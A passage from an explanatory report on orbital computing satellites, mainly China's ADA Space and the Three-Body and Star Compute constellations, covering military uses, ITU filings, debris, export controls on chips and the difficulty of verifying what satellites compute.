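Governments may want computers in orbit even if computing on the ground stays cheaper. NSDPI argues that the strategic value of orbital data centers may outweigh their cost, partly because they could keep working if an enemy attacked power grids or fiber networks. China and the United States also compete for orbits and radio frequencies, and American export rules restrict which chips Chinese satellite builders can buy.

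### Finding a ship in ten minutes

Suppose a satellite photographs a warship moving at 20 knots, or 37 kilometers an hour. If analysts on the ground find the ship in the picture an hour later, by then it could be anywhere in a circle of about 4,300 square kilometers. If a computer on the satellite finds the ship and sends out its position within ten minutes, the circle covers about 120 square kilometers.

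As with a fire alert, this works only if a relay satellite or a ground station is in view. A coast guard could use the same software to look for smugglers, so a satellite's ability to find ships is weak evidence of military use.

NSDPI makes the most serious claims about China's computing satellites. It writes that the Three-Body constellation serves purposes such as maneuvering against other spacecraft, cyberattacks on space systems, and jamming. It gives no example of this, and the equipment announced for the first twelve satellites does not include a jammer. NSDPI also writes that more than 2,000 satellites are planned for the constellation, about twice Zhejiang Lab's figure, so it may have confused the project with Star Compute.

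NSDPI also argues that China can hardly be going to space because it has run out of computers on the ground, since only 20 to 30 percent of its data center capacity is in use. This is a good objection to the energy argument for Chinese orbital data centers. It doesn't show that the existing satellites have a military purpose, because idle servers on the ground can't help a satellite send its pictures down faster.

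NSDPI also argues that a constellation is hard to destroy because an enemy would have to hit many satellites. This hardly applies to ADA Space's constellation for now, since Libra alone seems to have about two thirds of its computing power.

There is better evidence that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want large satellite constellations for communications. MERICS reports that Starlink's usefulness in Ukraine surprised the PLA, and that PLA researchers have studied ways to disable an opponent's satellites. CSIS cites a July 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper on the importance of low-orbit constellations for military communications and relaying intelligence. CSIS also writes that LandSpace, whose rocket carried the eight satellites in October, was founded under China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs commercial technology toward military as well as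 civilian uses. None of this shows that the PLA uses ADA Space's computers, but its interest in fast communications through satellites suggests that it would probably want fast analysis in orbit too.

Chinese sources describe civilian purposes. In a report on space computing, the state broadcaster CGTN cites the need to process data quickly and the supply of solar energy, and doesn't mention the military. ADA Space's examples include forest fires, city management and tourism. State media would have little reason to advertise a military use, so their silence is weak evidence that there is none. American interest in military use is more open, and NSDPI itself suggests using orbital data centers to analyze images and intercepted signals.

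### ADA Space's customers and suppliers

Four of ADA Space's five largest customers in 2025 were companies in Sichuan and Anhui, three of them state-owned. The fifth was evidently Zhejiang Lab. ADA Space doesn't describe any of the five as military, but it also doesn't name them.

ADA Space says its contracts will require customers to use its products for civilian purposes, and that it checks whether a sale involves military use. It also promises not to build or operate satellites that take pictures sharper than half a meter per pixel. But a picture at half a meter per pixel still shows aircraft on a runway, and a state-owned customer could pass it to the PLA without telling ADA Space.

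ADA Space has disclosed two small purchases from suppliers affected by American sanctions. It bought data services for 1.5 million yuan under a 2019 agreement with a company whose parent the United States sanctioned in 2023. In March 2023 it agreed to pay 1 million yuan for sensors that locate the Sun, from another company that the United States sanctioned that year. It received and paid for the sensors shortly after the sanctions took effect. ADA Space says it has stopped dealing with both suppliers, and its lawyers consider the risk of sanctions against it low. The purchases do not show that it sold anything to a military.

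American lists of Chinese military companies are not a reliable guide to military use, because a company can be listed without evidence that soldiers use its products. The June 2026 list (Federal Register, 2026) includes the security software company Qihoo 360 partly because of its ties to China's industry ministry.

### How to reserve an orbit

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the international register of satellite frequencies. A government files on behalf of its operators, listing the frequencies, the orbits and the number of satellites. It must then work out with earlier filers how to avoid interference, so filing first is an advantage. Other countries may still fly satellites at the same altitude if they use other frequencies or avoid interfering, because a filing does not reserve the physical space.

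China filed with the ITU for about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations between 25 and 31 December 2025, according to Chinascope's *China Submits Record 203,000 Satellite Applications to ITU*. CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each, account for most of them (CGTN, 2026). The institute that filed for both was registered in China only on 30 December, according to Hill, who asks in the blog post *Weekly Wrap* whether the ITU's process needs a review. China Mobile made two of the smaller filings, for 2,520 and 144 satellites, according to China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites*.

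IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* describes the filings as part of a strategy for satellite broadband, so it would be a mistake to count the satellites as planned computing satellites. ADA Space already had its own registration for 3,156 satellites.

The ITU sets deadlines to stop countries from reserving frequencies they never use. In the main bands for communications constellations, an operator has seven years from filing to start using its frequencies with a first satellite. It must then launch 10 percent of the constellation within nine years of filing, half within twelve and all within fourteen. The table applies this timetable to CTC-1 and CTC-2 together and compares it with the 371 payloads China launched in 2025.

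| Deadline | Satellites required | Average per year since the previous stage | Compared with all Chinese payloads in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2032 | 1 in each constellation | | |
| December 2034 | About 19,300 | 2,100 (counted from filing) | 6 times |
| December 2037 | About 96,700 | 25,800 | 70 times |
| December 2039 | About 193,400 | 48,400 | 130 times |

An operator that has launched its first satellite but misses a later deadline loses only part of its filing. If it misses the 10 percent deadline, it may keep rights for ten times the number of satellites it has launched, and if it misses the 50 percent deadline, twice the number. For example, if China has launched 2,000 CTC satellites by the end of 2034, it could keep rights for 20,000. This gives every country a reason to file for far more satellites than it expects to build.

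*The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) argues that China's filing is too large to be a near-term deployment plan. According to Alta Grove's *China with recent ITU filings for 200000 satellites calls for greater transparency*, China's radio authority calls such filings routine and points out that operators must submit them two to seven years before launch. Both are probably right, because the rules explain why China filed early but not why it asked for so many satellites.

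Three American companies have applied for a total of about 1.14 million satellites, more than five times the number in China's December filings. SpaceX applied for a million, Starcloud for 88,000 and Blue Origin for 51,600. The comparison is rough because the American companies applied to the FCC, while China filed with the ITU.

MERICS writes that Guowang and Thousand Sails each need 10 percent of their satellites in orbit by the end of 2026 to keep their full rights, and calls this impossible. That date looks too early for Guowang, which China filed for in September 2020. By the usual timetable, its 10 percent deadline falls in 2029.

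ADA Space has not published its filing date. Its production plan allows at most 132 satellites by the end of 2028. If the same rules apply to its frequencies and it has that many in orbit at the 10 percent deadline, it could keep rights for 1,320 satellites, less than half of the 2,800 it wants.

### Collisions, debris and telescopes

If ten times as many satellites share the same orbits, close approaches become roughly a hundred times as common, because each satellite can meet ten times as many others. Computing satellites add to the crowding because many of their designers want the same dawn-dusk orbit. Satellites at the same altitude but in slightly different planes cross each other's paths twice per orbit while traveling at about 7.5 kilometers per second.

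Debris lasts much longer at high altitudes. Air resistance usually brings a dead satellite down from 500 kilometers within several years, but from 800 kilometers the fall can take more than a century. ADA Space says its satellites will fall and burn up completely after three to five years of service. That is plausible near 500 kilometers but harder near 1,000 kilometers, the top of the range for its planned constellation, unless the satellites use engines to come down.

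Orbital Chenguang's data centers, planned for altitudes of 700 to 800 kilometers, would be much larger targets, with about 5.6 square kilometers of solar panels each. If 3,000 tracked objects shared that range of altitudes, they would hit panels of this size dozens of times a year unless the data center moved out of the way. NSDPI notes that very long panels bend and oscillate, which makes it difficult to move the data center.

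Spacecraft that can remove debris are dual-use. China's Shijian-21 docked with another satellite and moved it to a different orbit, and it could in principle do the same to another operator's working satellite. NSDPI says the United States lacks this ability, but a commercial American spacecraft, MEV-1, docked with a communications satellite in 2020 and moved it.

MERICS reports that China has accused Starlink of increasing the risk of collisions and leaving too little room for developing countries. The December filings make that complaint less credible, although most of the satellites now crowding low orbit are Starlink's.

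Astronomers worry about orbital data centers because satellites reflect sunlight, leaving bright streaks across long exposures, and their radio transmitters can drown out faint signals from space. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is almost always in sunlight and often passes overhead at twilight, when astronomers look for asteroids close to the Sun. But its solar panels face the Sun, so an observer on the dark side of the Earth mostly sees their unlit backs. The body, antennas and panel edges can still reflect light. A one-gigawatt data center orbiting at 750 kilometers, with its panels in a square, would look about a third as wide as the full Moon.

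### Chips the United States controls

Chinese companies have named few of the processors in their satellites. MetaX made a processor on one Zhejiang Lab satellite, and indirect evidence suggests that Group 01 uses small Nvidia computers. ADA Space says its AI payloads combine GPUs with FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire by software), and that the FPGAs handle control and prepare the data. It uses off-the-shelf computing modules with backups, and has paid an outside company to develop some of the modules.

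American rules treat radiation-hardened chips separately from ordinary AI chips. The United States generally bars exports to China of radiation-hardened chips for spacecraft. In August 2022 it added seven Chinese space and electronics organizations to its Entity List, which means exporters need a license to supply them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions imposed on seven entities* lists CASC's 772 Institute among them.

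The 772 Institute makes hardened chips itself, including some in the core module of China's space station. MERICS finds that China is now basically self-sufficient in such chips, though they are less advanced than those of leading Western firms. The chief scientist of CASC's program says that American controls pushed Chinese researchers to develop their own. He has an obvious reason to say so, but China's self-sufficiency is consistent with his account. Hardened chips matter less for AI satellites, which seem to rely mostly on ordinary processors.

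The rules for AI chips depend on speed. Under the October 2023 version, a chip generally needed a license for export to China if it could do more than about 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and some slower chips needed one too. Washington has since changed what it licenses, so this limit shows how the controls work but is not a guide to what a company can buy today. The small Nvidia computers that Group 01 seems to use are rated at 248 trillion, so the controls were never much of an obstacle to a satellite that sorts its own pictures.

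Libra, by contrast, would need at least 53 chips at that limit to reach its nominal 32 quadrillion operations per second, or about 27 if ADA Space uses a common rating method that doubles their rated speed. Eight Nvidia H800s would also reach 32 quadrillion by that method. Nvidia sold the H800 legally in China until October 2023, so the presence of American chips of this class on Libra would not prove that anyone broke the rules. Libra could equally well use Chinese chips.

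Export controls can hardly stop a few test satellites, because they need so few chips. The full Star Compute constellation would need more than 100,000 chips, even if they were as fast as Nvidia's B200, so controls could matter a great deal. Chinese chips could be used instead, but any difference in efficiency matters more in orbit, where extra power adds weight. If they need 20 kilowatts for work that other chips do with 10, the satellite gets about 400 kilograms heavier, at 40 kilograms per kilowatt.

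### Can anyone check what a satellite computes?

Chips on a satellite are harder to inspect than chips in a data center on the ground, where an inspector can walk in and count them. Computers in orbit are still subject to the law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space. In China, a company needs approval from the planning agency before it builds a satellite and a radio license before it launches one.

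Supervision can still fail. ADA Space built five satellites before December 2023 without the planning agency's approval, although it had radio licenses for them. The company faced a maximum fine of about 300,000 yuan, or 1 percent of the average price of a satellite in its order book. ADA Space later reported the omission itself and received approval for its next 60 satellites.

Large computers are also hard to hide in orbit. Other countries can detect launches and track satellites, and the area of the solar panels limits how much power a computer can use continuously. About 15 of SpaceX's AI1 satellites, with around 10,000 square meters of panels in total, would need a year to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's AI law. Telescopes and radar could probably detect these satellites more easily than inspectors could find the same chips in a warehouse.

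Outside observers would have much more trouble learning what the computers are doing. Laser links are hard to intercept. An inspection before launch would soon be out of date because Zhejiang Lab can install a new model on its satellites within two days. A satellite could use the same camera and chips to look for wildfires one week and warships the next.
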